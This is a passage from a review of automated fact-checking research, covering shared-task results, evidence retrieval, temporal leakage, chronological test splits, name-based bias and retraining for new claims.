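The organisers supplied a store of web pages for each claim, averaging 955 documents in 2024. It contained the gold evidence and results from Google searches based on the annotators' questions and answers, so it was much easier to search than the open web. Akhtar and colleagues compared ways of searching for evidence on 20 claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 of them, questions written by a language model found it for 9, and the annotators' questions found it for 16. The 2025 winner searched with the claim alone, but in a store that already included results from searches based on the annotators' questions.

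The two winning scores are not comparable because the evidence test changed. Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, a paper on the winning system, give the 2025 results under both tests:

| System | 2025 score, old evidence test | 2025 score, new evidence test |
|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU (first) | 41% | 33% |
| HUMANE (second) | 45% | 27% |
| SANCTUARY (third) | 16% | 25% |
| Baseline | 50% | 20% |

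Under the old test, the baseline would have won and SANCTUARY would have come last. AIC CTU had entered the 2024 contest with almost the same design and scored 50%, so its score on the same test fell by 9 points.

Even that comparison probably overstates the drop. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that a date-format error had put later pages, including fact-checks, into the 2024 store for some of the newer claims. AIC CTU scored 55% on the newer claims and 45% on the older ones, which the error did not affect. The fairest comparison is therefore 45% on claims up to December 2021 against 41% on claims from 2024. Between the two tests, the team also replaced GPT-4o with an open model of 14 billion parameters.

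The systems in the 2024 contest averaged 27% on the older claims and 30% on the newer ones. Three teams ran their own Google searches instead of using the faulty store. One of them scored 2 points higher on the newer claims than on the older ones, while the other two scored 3 points and 1 point lower, so there is little sign that the newer claims were harder.

The new evidence test suggests a larger drop. Ullrich and Drchal's system scored 42% on development claims from 2020 and 33% on the 2024 claims. However, they ran the judge themselves for the first score, and their judge may have been more lenient than the official one. The mix of claims had also changed, with numerical claims rising from 22% of the original test set to 39% of the 2025 set. The winner scored only 17% on numerical claims, compared with 40% on claims about events and properties.

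*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 contest that used claims combining text with images and again allowed closed models. The winner scored 54.6% and the baseline 11.4%, but these figures are not comparable with earlier ones because the evidence had to meet a lower threshold. Part of the winner's advantage may have come from reading more pages. Many entries in the supplied store were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices, so the winning team downloaded the pages again with better software, which added 24.4% more text to the test evidence for the written part of the claims. Six of the seven systems, including the baseline, did better on claims from after January 2025 than on earlier ones, but there were only 22 later claims.

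### Nine models on four datasets

Usmanova and colleagues tested the same models on four datasets to see whether good results on one carried over to the others. They used AVeriTeC and SciFact, along with Climate-FEVER, which pairs real climate claims with Wikipedia sentences, and ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts with scientific abstracts.

They included AIC CTU and SANCTUARY, which they call the runner-up although it officially came third. The table shows the percentage of relevant documents that each search method placed in its first five results. Word overlap is the number of distinct words that a claim and its gold evidence share, divided by the number that appear in either. The AVeriTeC row uses an approximate match, so its percentages are not comparable with those in the other rows.

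| Dataset | Documents to search | Word overlap | TF-IDF | AIC CTU | SANCTUARY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 5,183 | 0.087 | 21.7% | 73.1% | 65.0% |
| Climate-FEVER | 5,240 | 0.122 | 13.8% | 24.3% | 19.3% |
| AVeriTeC | 32,818 | 0.093 | 12.6% | 7.5% | 7.7% |
| ClimateCheck | 394,269 | 0.047 | 8.0% | 10.2% | 11.6% |

Embedding-based search helped most on SciFact, where experts wrote the claims. On ClimateCheck, every method missed almost 90% of the relevant abstracts. Usmanova and colleagues emphasise the gap between informal posts and scientific prose, but ClimateCheck also has 76 times as many documents as SciFact, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these two differences.

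The next table shows macro-F1 out of 100 for the final verdicts. Two of the models are logistic regression classifiers, which give each word a weight for each verdict and add up the weights. DistilRoBERTa and Longformer are fairly small language models. Usmanova and colleagues trained these four models on claims from each dataset, without evidence. They did not train the Llama models or the two contest systems on these datasets for the experiment.

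| Model | Input | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | None | 23.3 | 33.2 | 32.8 | 21.8 |
| Logistic regression, TF-IDF | Claim | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Logistic regression, BM25 | Claim | 32.2 | 42.3 | 56.9 | 38.6 |
| DistilRoBERTa | Claim | 37.4 | 42.5 | 60.5 | 32.3 |
| Longformer | Claim | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.3 |
| Llama 8B | Claim | 28.6 | 38.7 | 46.5 | 30.1 |
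| Llama 8B | Claim and search results | 39.5 | 41.1 | 28.1 | 36.3 |
| Llama 70B | Claim | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 70B | Claim and search results | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | Claim and search results | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | Claim and search results | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

SANCTUARY had by far the best score on SciFact, but it did slightly worse than random guessing on ClimateCheck. A classifier that only adds up word weights scored almost twice as high as SANCTUARY on ClimateCheck without using any evidence.

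To find out how much of this was due to search, Usmanova and colleagues changed the evidence and kept the Llama models the same. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change | Model | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding search results to the claim | Llama 8B | +21.6 | +0.3 | −24.4 | +3.9 |
| Adding search results to the claim | Llama 70B | +6.8 | +0.3 | −19.4 | +20.1 |
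| Replacing search results with gold evidence | Llama 8B | +16 | +19 | +14 | +20 |
| Replacing search results with gold evidence | Llama 70B | +14 | +18 | +15 | +22 |

Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck. Gold evidence helped both models on every dataset, but poor search can't explain the whole problem on ClimateCheck. Llama 8B scored 24.4 points lower with search results than with no evidence, and gold evidence recovered only about 14 of those points, so the model still did better with no evidence than with the right evidence. The two comparisons used different word-based search methods, so this calculation is approximate. Llama may have had trouble relating slang and sarcasm to a formal abstract, even when it had the right one.

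The benefit of search also depends on how the model behaves without it. Without search, Llama 70B labelled over 85% of Climate-FEVER claims "refuted", when fewer than 20% were. Much of the 20-point gain from search probably came from correcting this tendency.

Bad search results can affect stronger models too. Usmanova and colleagues ran a smaller test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, using the same prompt with different evidence. They also tried a two-round setup, in which the model read three passages and then either gave a verdict or asked for a second search that returned eight. It asked for the second search on about a quarter of the AVeriTeC claims and a third of the ClimateCheck claims.

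| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct on AVeriTeC (63 claims) | Correct on ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 (81.0%) | 38 (69.1%) |
| One search | 24 (38.1%) | 33 (60.0%) |
| Up to two searches | 30 (47.6%) | 31 (56.4%) |
| Gold evidence | 55 (87.3%) | 39 (70.9%) |

On AVeriTeC, a single search cut the number of correct verdicts by more than half. The model may have memorized many of these claims, which all date from 2023 or earlier, but failed to use that knowledge when given irrelevant text. Some of its errors may also have been reasonable. The Llama models were told to base their verdicts on the evidence. If Claude was too, "not enough information" would be the right answer to an irrelevant passage, though it would be scored as wrong against the dataset's label.

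On ClimateCheck, gold evidence led to only one more correct verdict than no evidence, so better search could do little to improve the verdicts. Both tests used TF-IDF for search, which is much weaker than a commercial search engine.

### How far to trust the comparison

The simple classifiers had an advantage on ClimateCheck because they had trained on 2,559 of its claims, while the contest systems had trained on none. Their win therefore shows that labelled claims from the same source help, not that simple methods check facts better. The same kind of training was not enough on SciFact, where SANCTUARY beat all four trained classifiers by at least 26 points. ClimateCheck's wording also seems unusually informative, since the trained classifiers beat guessing by the widest margin there.

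The published ClimateCheck scores are also inconsistent. SANCTUARY's macro-F1 is given as 31.5, but its F1 scores for the three verdicts average about 51. Llama 70B's macro-F1 with search results is given as 32.0, but its three scores average about 50. If the higher figures are right, SANCTUARY lost 19 points between SciFact and ClimateCheck, not 39, and search improved Llama 70B's macro-F1. On either set of figures, the simple classifiers score highest and Llama 8B does worse with search results than without them.

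The labels are noisy. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 errors from across the datasets, and both judged 38% of them to be mislabelled or debatable. The researchers suggest treating gaps of less than about 5 accuracy points as possible noise. That threshold is rough because the sample was small and the reviewers were language models, but the largest differences are well above it.

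### Evidence published after the claim

A fact-checker's article is often the clearest evidence against a false claim, but it does not exist when the claim first appears. *Temporal leakage* occurs when a test includes evidence published after the claim. This makes a system look better at checking new claims than it is, because the later evidence may already contain the verdict.

In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych checked whether MultiFC's evidence for 16,244 false claims contained links to fact-checking sites or phrases that give away the verdict. It did for 69.7% of the claims. They then inspected 100 of the remaining claims by hand and found leaked evidence for 32. If that rate holds for the rest, the total is nearly 80%.

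Removing fact-checking sites is not enough, because other pages repeat their conclusions. For example, a Pinterest page used the words "fake news" to describe the claim that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group.

Leaked evidence made BERT much more accurate. Given PolitiFact claims and their evidence, it predicted the right rating for 59% of the claims with leaked evidence and 26% of the others. On Snopes, the figures were 69% and 57%. Claims with and without leaked evidence had different mixtures of ratings, but Glockner and colleagues confirmed the effect by testing the model on the same claims with leaked evidence and with other evidence.

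AVeriTeC's annotators were supposed to use only evidence published before the claim, but the dataset includes some later pages. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, looked for publication dates on the source pages for 5,565 answers. They found reliable dates for 2,232, of which 18.8% were later than the claim.

They then tested a language model on AVeriTeC's true and false claims, first with only evidence known to predate the claim and then with all the evidence. Accuracy rose from 78.2% to 84.4%, but they attribute only 3.1 points of this gain to hindsight. The first test also excluded pages they could not date, which left 54% of the claims with no evidence, so some of the gain came from giving the model more evidence.

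The usual precaution is to search only pages published before the claim. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) uses the search engine's date filter to do this for its collection of numerical claims, and also excludes more than 150 fact-checking sites. Lu and Setiawan found that 4.1% of the collection's evidence was still published after the claim. Including this later evidence barely changed the model's accuracy, partly because the five top-ranked pieces of evidence were the same with or without it for 70.4% of claims.

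Date filters are less reliable when a page changes after publication. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested Google's filter on 393 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained important information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one revealed the answer. Some pages had been updated, and others displayed links to newer stories. The same problem would affect any test that relies on these filters, including tests that use claims instead of forecasting questions. The study recommends searching saved copies of the web from the right date instead.

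### False claims that nothing contradicts

Even a perfect search may find nothing that contradicts a new false claim. PolitiFact checked a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make Covid-19 vaccines. No one had published a statement that vaccine production would not kill sharks, because no one had reason to. The fact-checkers instead found that the claim rested on the false assumption that the vaccines used squalene harvested from sharks.

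Glockner and colleagues studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 100 such claims. They set aside 25 that depended on images, scam websites or similar material, and sorted the rest by the main method used:

| Main method | Claims (of 75) |
|---|---|
| Showing that the claimant's source or reasoning did not support the claim | 35 |
| Finding evidence that directly contradicted the claim | 20 |
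| Tracing the claim to an unreliable source, such as satire | 14 |
| Finding no trusted evidence for the claim | 5 |
| Relying entirely on expert statements | 1 |

Only 20 of the 75 claims had the kind of evidence that a FEVER-style system looks for. In 49 cases, the fact-checkers had to know where the claim came from. For example, one claim described a protest against gas extraction in the Netherlands as a protest against Covid-19 measures. An accurate report of the gas protest refutes the claim only if the reader knows that both are about the same event.

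A system that searches using only the claim's text can't establish that connection. If it finds the report anyway, it should answer "not enough information", since there could have been two protests. That answer would count as an error in the dataset because the fact-checkers rated the claim false.

The exact proportions may not hold elsewhere, since the sample covers two American sites and some claims fit more than one category. The argument also applies only to systems that ignore a claim's origin. Glockner and colleagues recommend building systems that trace it, as journalists do. AVeriTeC partly supports this by giving each claim's speaker and date, and its evidence stores include results from searches about the claim's origin. But its annotators wrote their questions after reading the fact-check, so they already knew which source or assumption to investigate. That probably helps explain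 why searching with their questions found complete evidence so much more often than searching with the claim alone.

Searching for a false claim can also turn up text that supports it. Among the 100 false MultiFC claims that Glockner and colleagues inspected for leaks, only 15 had refuting evidence that did not come from a fact-check, while 40 had supporting evidence. For 35 of those 40, the supporting text was misinformation, and a verifier that treated it as reliable would have labelled the claim "supported". The other five came true after someone made them, and their supporting evidence dated from after that change.

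## New events and facts that have changed

A newsroom that installs a verifier today will use it on claims about events more recent than its training data. Some of the facts behind older claims will also have changed. Researchers simulate the first problem with a *chronological split*, which puts older claims in the training set and newer ones in the test set. The most detailed comparisons with random splits come from *rumour detection*, the related task of sorting social media posts into rumours and other posts.

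### Why random splits flatter a model

Posts about the same event arrive in bursts, and researchers often collect and label them one event at a time. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) points out that many nearly identical posts then carry the same label. A random split puts some of these posts in the training set and others in the test set. For example, the Twitter 15 collection contains two posts about the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker, which differ only in whether they use "who" or "that". A model trained on one can label the other from memory.

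*It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) measured the effect on four collections of posts. The researchers sorted rumours and other posts separately by date, trained models on the oldest 70% of each and tested them on the newest 20%. The models' only input was the text of the post. BERTweet (for English) and ERNIE (for Chinese) are related to BERT. Each table cell gives macro-F1 on a random split, then on the chronological one.

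| Dataset | Posts | Logistic regression | BERT | BERTweet or ERNIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 742 | 85.0 → 41.4 | 87.9 → 52.8 | 90.4 → 55.2 |
| Twitter 16 | 410 | 89.3 → 48.7 | 91.5 → 47.2 | 89.3 → 45.1 |
| PHEME | 5,802 | 80.9 → 63.5 | 84.8 → 75.7 | 85.0 → 71.0 |
| Weibo | 4,664 | 90.1 → 77.9 | 91.2 → 87.5 | 92.5 → 88.5 |

On the two Twitter collections, models that looked excellent did little better than guessing, which would score about 50. Near-copies explain surprisingly little of this. Mu and colleagues counted the test posts that differed from a training post by only two or three words. Their counts for BERT make it possible to leave those posts out and recalculate its accuracy:

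| Dataset | Near-copies in random test set | Accuracy, random split | Same, without near-copies | Accuracy, chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 | 23% | 91.9% | 89.5% | 57.4% |
| Twitter 16 | 31% | 94.0% | 93.0% | 58.5% |
| PHEME | 16% | 87.1% | 86.1% | 74.1% |
| Weibo | 14% | 93.0% | 92.4% | 89.4% |

Shared topics seem to matter much more. PHEME covers nine breaking-news events, so Mu and colleagues also trained on eight of them and tested on the ninth. BERT's macro-F1 was 70.7 and logistic regression's was 63.2, about as low as on the chronological split. An unfamiliar event was enough to cause the drop, even when some of the training events came later than the test event.

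The Twitter results have another flaw. In Twitter 16 and Weibo, the rumours and the other posts come from separate periods, so a post's date reveals its label. In *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*, Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on dates alone, and it predicted the labels in Twitter 15 and Twitter 16 far too well. A model that reads the text can infer the date from the events people mention. This may mislead it on a chronological split, since the newest rumours can be closer in time to ordinary posts than to older rumours. The scores on random splits of these two collections are therefore too high, and those on chronological splits may be too low.

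### Comments, profiles and images

Models might detect new rumours better if they also used people's reactions to them. A follow-up paper, *Examining the Limitations of Computational Rumor Detection Models Trained on Static Datasets* (Mu, Song and colleagues, 2023), tested models that use more than the post. The models were trained on older posts and tested on newer ones, then the order was reversed. The table shows accuracy for the best model on each random split.

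| Dataset | Model reads the post and | Random split | Trained on older posts | Trained on newer posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter 15 (four labels) | Network of replies | 83.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% |
| Twitter 16 (four labels) | Network of replies | 85.4% | 48.9% | 51.7% |
| Weibo 16 | Comments | 95.5% | 94.6% | 79.2% |
| Weibo 20 | Comments | 95.9% | 85.0% | 94.0% |
| Sun-MM | Image | 85.3% | 70.7% | 82.1% |

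The extra information did not prevent the losses. On Sun-MM, the model trained on older posts scored about the same as always choosing the collection's most common label. Whether training on older or newer posts caused the larger loss varied by collection. Training on older posts lowered the score by one point on Weibo 16 and eleven on Weibo 20, while training on newer posts lowered it by sixteen on Weibo 16 and two on Weibo 20. The loss depends on which events are in the test set, so one chronological split gives only a rough idea of how well a model will perform on future posts.

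Mu and colleagues then tested a model that read only user profiles, without the post itself. On the random split of Twitter 15, it was right 38.3% of the time, and adding the text raised this to 73.9%. On newer posts, adding the text raised accuracy only from 37.5% to 41.3%. Most of what the model had learned from the wording was useful only for familiar events.

They conclude that information about users and comments is mostly unaffected by time, but the results for comments don't fully support this. A model that used only comments fell from 92.9% to 73.0% on Weibo 16 when it was trained on newer posts, and from 92.5% to 85.1% on Weibo 20 when it was trained on older ones. The comments on false rumours contained words such as "false" and "really?". A system can't use these doubts until readers have posted them, which is too late for a rumour that has just appeared.

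### How far the rumour results carry over

None of these rumour detection models compares a post with evidence, so their task is closer to the claim-only classification described earlier than to fact-checking with evidence. PHEME's two labels separate rumours, true or false, from other posts. The Weibo collections combine debunked rumours with posts from mainstream news organisations, so a model can score well by recognising how journalists write.

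Collections of professional fact-checks also cover many more events, and the performance of claim-only models declines more slowly on these collections. In *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations*, Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2022) trained BERT and an older neural network, a Bi-LSTM, on the earlier claims in two such collections. They tested both models on other claims from the training period and on claims from two later periods. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

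| Collection and model | Same period | First later period | Second later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-FACT, BERT | 38.2 | 37.4 | 38.2 |
| X-FACT, Bi-LSTM | 34.3 | 31.6 | 30.0 |
| FactCheck, BERT | 71.1 | 70.6 | 73.5 |
| FactCheck, Bi-LSTM | 55.6 | 51.7 | 49.8 |

BERT's performance did not decline, even on FactCheck claims from 2020 and 2021, although its training claims ended in May 2019. The Bi-LSTM lost four to six points. Large losses over time are therefore not inevitable, and they are most likely when the training data cover few events and most claims about each event have the same label. However, BERT's scores on X-FACT were low to begin with, so it may have learned only crude clues that happened to stay useful.

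### PolitiFact statements from after GPT-4's cutoff

LIAR's statements are undated, so researchers can't split the dataset by date. For *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues instead built LIAR-New from 1,957 newer statements. These also come from PolitiFact, which checked them between late September 2021 and mid-November 2022. The researchers left the 27 from September 2021 out of their tests because most of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4 ends that month. PolitiFact's verdicts on the rest are therefore unlikely to be in that data.

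Three annotators judged whether each statement could be checked as worded. They labelled 927 statements "possible" to check and 581 "hard", because important context was missing. The other 449 were "impossible", such as "The senator said the earth is flat", which does not identify the senator. These judgements are not clear-cut, since in 342 cases one annotator chose "possible" and another "impossible", and they had to reconsider the label.

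Pelrine and colleagues tested a RoBERTa-large model trained on LIAR's six ratings, and GPT-4 with no training examples. Both models received only the statement and classified it as true or false. Each cell gives accuracy, then macro-F1.

| Statements | RoBERTa | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible to check | 79.4%, 57.3 | 91.0%, 73.7 |
| Hard to check | 63.9%, 60.9 | 74.0%, 68.8 |
| Impossible to check | 83.6%, 71.5 | 71.0%, 58.5 |
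| All | 75.8%, 64.0 | 81.2%, 68.8 |

GPT-4 did better than RoBERTa on statements that can be checked, but worse on those too vague to check. Facts can't settle a vague statement, so a model has to use other clues to label it correctly, such as the subject or the tone. RoBERTa's success on these statements suggests that it relied on such clues, while GPT-4 relied more on general knowledge.

Comparing one model's scores across the groups is less reliable, because the groups probably contain different shares of true statements. RoBERTa's macro-F1 rises between the first two groups while its accuracy falls by more than 15 points, as expected if more of the "hard" statements were true. Comparing the two models within each group avoids this problem, and the reversal appears in both measures.

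Accuracy alone is a misleading measure of both models on LIAR-New because about 85% of its statements are false, compared with 44% in LIAR's training set. A program that always answered "false" would be more accurate (85.0%) than GPT-4 or RoBERTa, but its macro-F1 would be only about 46.

RoBERTa's scores do not show that it did worse on LIAR-New than on LIAR. Its F1 was 64.1 on LIAR and 64.0 on LIAR-New, and its accuracy rose from 64.7% to 75.8%. The F1 for LIAR weights each verdict by how common it is, while the one for LIAR-New is macro-F1, but this makes little difference because the two verdicts are nearly balanced in LIAR. The larger share of false statements in LIAR-New should also have lowered macro-F1. If RoBERTa had been right on 64.7% of true statements and 64.7% of false ones in both datasets, it would have scored only about 56 on LIAR-New.

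The newer statements may have been easier to classify from their wording. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) found that language models without search became better at spotting false items from PolitiFact as the items became more recent. They did not improve in the same way on Snopes, where models needed to search for evidence on newer items. LIAR's test set also contains near-duplicates of training statements, which should have made the older test easier, but RoBERTa did no better on it.

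RoBERTa's weakness is clearer on CT-FAN-22, a collection of news articles labelled by 20 fact-checking sites. Pelrine and colleagues converted RoBERTa's LIAR ratings to "false", "partially false" and "true" and excluded articles labelled "other". On the English articles, RoBERTa reached 50.0% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 36.5, while GPT-4 reached 71.4% and 58.6. Always answering "false" would have given about 54% accuracy. But CT-FAN-22 differs from LIAR in its sources, labels and length of text, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of time. GPT-4 may also have seen some of these fact-checks in training.

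GPT-4's errors on LIAR-New came partly from missing information. When Pelrine and colleagues gave it PolitiFact's article with the verdict removed, its macro-F1 rose to 78.7, from a best of 68.8 without the article, and a later version of GPT-4 reached 90.7. Web search, which may not find such an article, helped less in a separate experiment by Thibault and colleagues, raising GPT-4's F1 on LIAR-New from 63.6 to 69.7.

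GPT-4 also scored lower on a French version of the statements, with a macro-F1 of 61.8, seven points below its English score. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that the language affected how it filled in missing context. For instance, "the president" may imply the American president in English and the French one in French.

### Letting the model decline

A system that has to answer "true" or "false" will guess when a statement is too vague. Pelrine and colleagues therefore gave GPT-4 a third option, "0.5", for when it was uncertain or lacked context. GPT-4 chose it for 906 statements, including 306 of the 449 "impossible" ones and 352 of the 581 "hard" ones.

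GPT-4 was 92.3% accurate on the statements it answered, and its macro-F1 was 76.8, eight points higher than before. Little of this gain came from better answers to checkable statements, where macro-F1 rose only from 73.7 to 75.1. GPT-4 declined to judge 248 of those statements, more than a quarter. On LIAR, it declined to judge 914 of 1,267 statements and was 82.2% accurate on the rest, compared with 66.5% when it had to judge them all.

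Declining some statements may be acceptable if a person reviews them. But a system's score on only the statements it answers can't be compared directly with the score of a system that answers everything.

Other datasets share LIAR's problem. Thibault and colleagues had eight experts and a language model examine samples from 29 datasets. All nine rated at least half of the claims as impossible to assess properly without searching for evidence. A test that gives models only the claim therefore partly measures how well they guess.

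### Names that go out of date

Names can stop being useful clues to whether a claim is false. Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, use the term *diachronic bias* for errors that arise because a dataset comes from one period. They ranked phrases by local mutual information, the measure that Schuster and colleagues used on FEVER. Among MultiFC claims from 2007 to 2015, 69% of the occurrences of "barack obama" were in false claims. In Constraint, a collection of Covid-19 posts from 2020, the figure was 98% for "donald trump" and 100% for "bill gates".

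Such a link can reverse within a year. Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, counted names in news items from Weibo, a Chinese social network:

| Name | 2010–2017: items, share false | 2018: items, share false |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 212, 73% | 59, 27% |
| Nanjing | 158, 69% | 51, 8% |
| Donald Trump | 29, 3% | 144, 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8, 0% | 95, 89% |

The early figures for Trump and Messi come from very few items, but those for the two cities are more reliable. A model that learned from the first period to classify news about Nanjing as false would have been wrong about most of it in 2018.

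Murayama and colleagues tried hiding the names. They deleted them, replaced each with a general label such as "person" or "location", or replaced people's names with an office from Wikidata, a public database. With the last method, Obama in 2015 and Trump in 2020 both become "President of the United States". They trained BERT on the altered text and measured its accuracy:

| Treatment of names | MultiFC to 2015, tested on Constraint | MultiFC 2012–2015, tested on MultiFC 2016–2018 |
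|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| All deleted | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| General labels | 68.0% | 63.9% |
| Offices for people | 68.9% | 66.4% |
| Offices for people, other names deleted | 66.9% | 67.1% |

The gain on Constraint is large, but that test changes the subject and source as well as the period. The second test stays within MultiFC, so it is a better guide to the effect of time. The best method added about three points on that test. The loss of accuracy on claims from the same period was usually small. Using offices, for example, lowered accuracy on MultiFC from 68.1% to 67.5%.

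The database can also give the wrong office for a person. In one example from Murayama and colleagues, a 2020 post about "PM Modi" becomes a post about the Chief Minister of Gujarat, a position Narendra Modi left in 2014.

Hiding names suits a model that judges style better than one that checks facts, because a verifier can't check whether Halep won Wimbledon if her name is hidden. Zhu and colleagues leave the names in. Their training method works much like product of experts, but it replaces the claim-only classifier with a model that takes only the names as input. Macro-F1 on later news rose in all ten comparisons, but only by 0.1 to 2.6 points. The method also hides or deletes random words during training, which may account for some of the gain.

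A name can also cue a fact that a large language model has memorised. Lu and Setiawan tested Qwen3-14B on 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without giving it evidence. When they masked the names, the share of true claims that the model labelled true fell from 42% to 13%. Overall accuracy fell by only three points, because the model labelled more claims false and most claims in the set were false.

Masking also makes a claim vaguer, so Lu and Setiawan repeated the test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text predates almost all of the events. GPT-2-XL became more likely to call the claims true when they were masked. Lu and Setiawan therefore attribute most of Qwen's drop to the loss of memorized information about how events turned out. That information helps with claims from 2020, but a model has none about events after its training cutoff.

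### When an old verdict stops being right

Chronological splits test how a system handles new claims, but not whether it will change its verdict on an old one. A verdict may need to change because the facts have changed, as when Halep won Wimbledon, or because only the evidence has. Lu and Setiawan's example of the second case is the theory that people made the Covid-19 virus in a laboratory. In April 2020, Facebook was deleting posts that promoted this theory because it considered the theory false. It began allowing them again in May 2021, because more people had come to take the possibility of a laboratory leak seriously.

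An archive can keep both verdicts on the Halep claim because each was correct for its date. Facebook's reversal is different because the origin of the virus did not change between 2020 and 2021. The new assessment therefore casts doubt on the old one, and someone would have to review the old verdict rather than just add a date to it.

Automated fact-checkers can check some claims against dated data. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) describes a method that translates each economic claim into a formal query and runs it on figures recorded over time. When new figures arrive, the system can run the query again without retraining. This works only for claims that a regularly updated data series can settle.

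For other claims, a system first has to detect that its knowledge may be out of date. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of six language models to predict whether a fact had changed since the model's training cutoff, with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.93. Since the training data could hardly have included the changes, the signal may reflect which kinds of fact tend to change, such as who holds an office. A fact-checker could use the classifier to decide when to search, but would still have to find the new fact.

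### Retraining on newer claims

The usual remedy for an outdated model is to retrain it on recent examples, and the need can be urgent. *Time-Aware Datasets are Adaptive Knowledgebases for the New Normal* (2022) trained classifiers on older datasets and the first three months of a collection of Covid-19 misinformation, and the classifiers' accuracy declined towards random guessing.

*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) shows that retraining helps in a different task, predicting which questions will attract engagement on an online forum. Without retraining, the classifier's AUROC fell in a year from about 0.76 to below 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Retraining every three months recovered much of the loss. Claims may age at a different rate, and BERT's stable scores on professional fact-checks suggest that some collections need retraining much less often.

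*Knowledge Enhanced Multi-modal Fake News Detection* (2021) tracked several models on celebrity news for 26 weeks after their training data ended. Those that relied on text lost accuracy in the first few weeks, then stayed fairly stable from week 5 to week 25. If claims follow the same pattern, a model retrained every three months would operate at the lower accuracy most of the time.

Models that use data on how a story spreads seem to become outdated more slowly. One model in *Fake News Detection on Social Media using Geometric Deep Learning* (2019) performed only 4% worse after 260 days. But these models have little data on a story until it has spread.

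Retraining also needs labels, and fact-checkers produce them slowly. *Weak Supervision for Fake News Detection via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses reports from readers to label new articles automatically. In its experiments, the quality of these labels remained stable over time, while a detector that used the articles' text did worse on later news. Reports are faster than professional checks, but they record readers' unverified suspicions.

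Retraining on newer labels can also introduce new shortcuts. A model retrained on the Weibo items from 2018 would no longer label news about Messi true by default, but it might learn to label it false instead. Training on items from several periods should weaken both associations, as long as someone removes old verdicts that no longer hold. If only the share of false claims has changed, users can adjust the model's probabilities, as described earlier, without retraining it.

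No retraining schedule can cover events from the last few hours, so a verifier needs current evidence and the ability to use it to check claims about them. The systems in the first AVeriTeC contest searched for evidence, which may be why they did no worse on average on the newer test claims than on the older ones.

Updating the underlying model can make a fact-checker less accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on the LIAR dataset fell from 66.5% in the March 2023 version to 56.0% in the June version, using the same prompt. A newsroom that uses a hosted model therefore has to repeat its tests after every update, preferably on claims from the past few weeks.

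## Whether large language models with web search avoid the problem

Many people who want to check a rumour have a chatbot but no purpose-built fact-checking tool. About one in ten American adults use a chatbot for news at least sometimes, according to *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026).

There are three reasons to expect a large language model with web search to handle reworded and new claims better than a verifier trained on FEVER. It has learned from a wide range of text, so unfamiliar wording and subjects should cause it less trouble. Its developers did not train it mainly on one collection of labelled claims, so it had less chance to learn the shortcuts of any one dataset. It can also look up events from after its training ended.

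Llama and the AVeriTeC contest systems did well on some datasets and badly on others, so broad training and search do not guarantee success. But several tests from 2026 use stronger models and newer claims.

### Claims from after the training cutoff

A language model's training data may include the fact-check of a test claim. If it does, a correct verdict shows only that the model has memorised the answer, a problem called *benchmark contamination*. Most tests on natural claims are vulnerable because fact-checks are public web pages. LIAR-New used statements too recent for GPT-4 to have memorised their verdicts, but those statements now predate the training cutoffs of current models.

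Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) add 1,000 claims to *VERITAS* every quarter so that its newest claims postdate the training of existing models. They have committed to doing this until at least the end of 2028. The dataset has 25,000 claims so far, from 104 fact-checking organisations and in 54 languages, and many come with images or videos. Later models may learn from the fact-checks, so only the latest quarter's claims are generally suitable for a reliable test. Restricting access to approved researchers helps keep the dataset out of training data, but the original articles remain online.

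Software carries out the whole update. It finds recent fact-checks, downloads each article and the post it examined, and uses language models to rewrite the claim as a self-contained statement. Four language models then read the fact-check and score the claim from −1 to +1. A high score means the claim is true, its images are in the right context and it leaves out nothing important. The software averages the four scores and discards claims whose scores vary widely. When people scored 204 of the claims, their scores fell in the same category as the software's (negative, uncertain or positive) for 97.5% of them.

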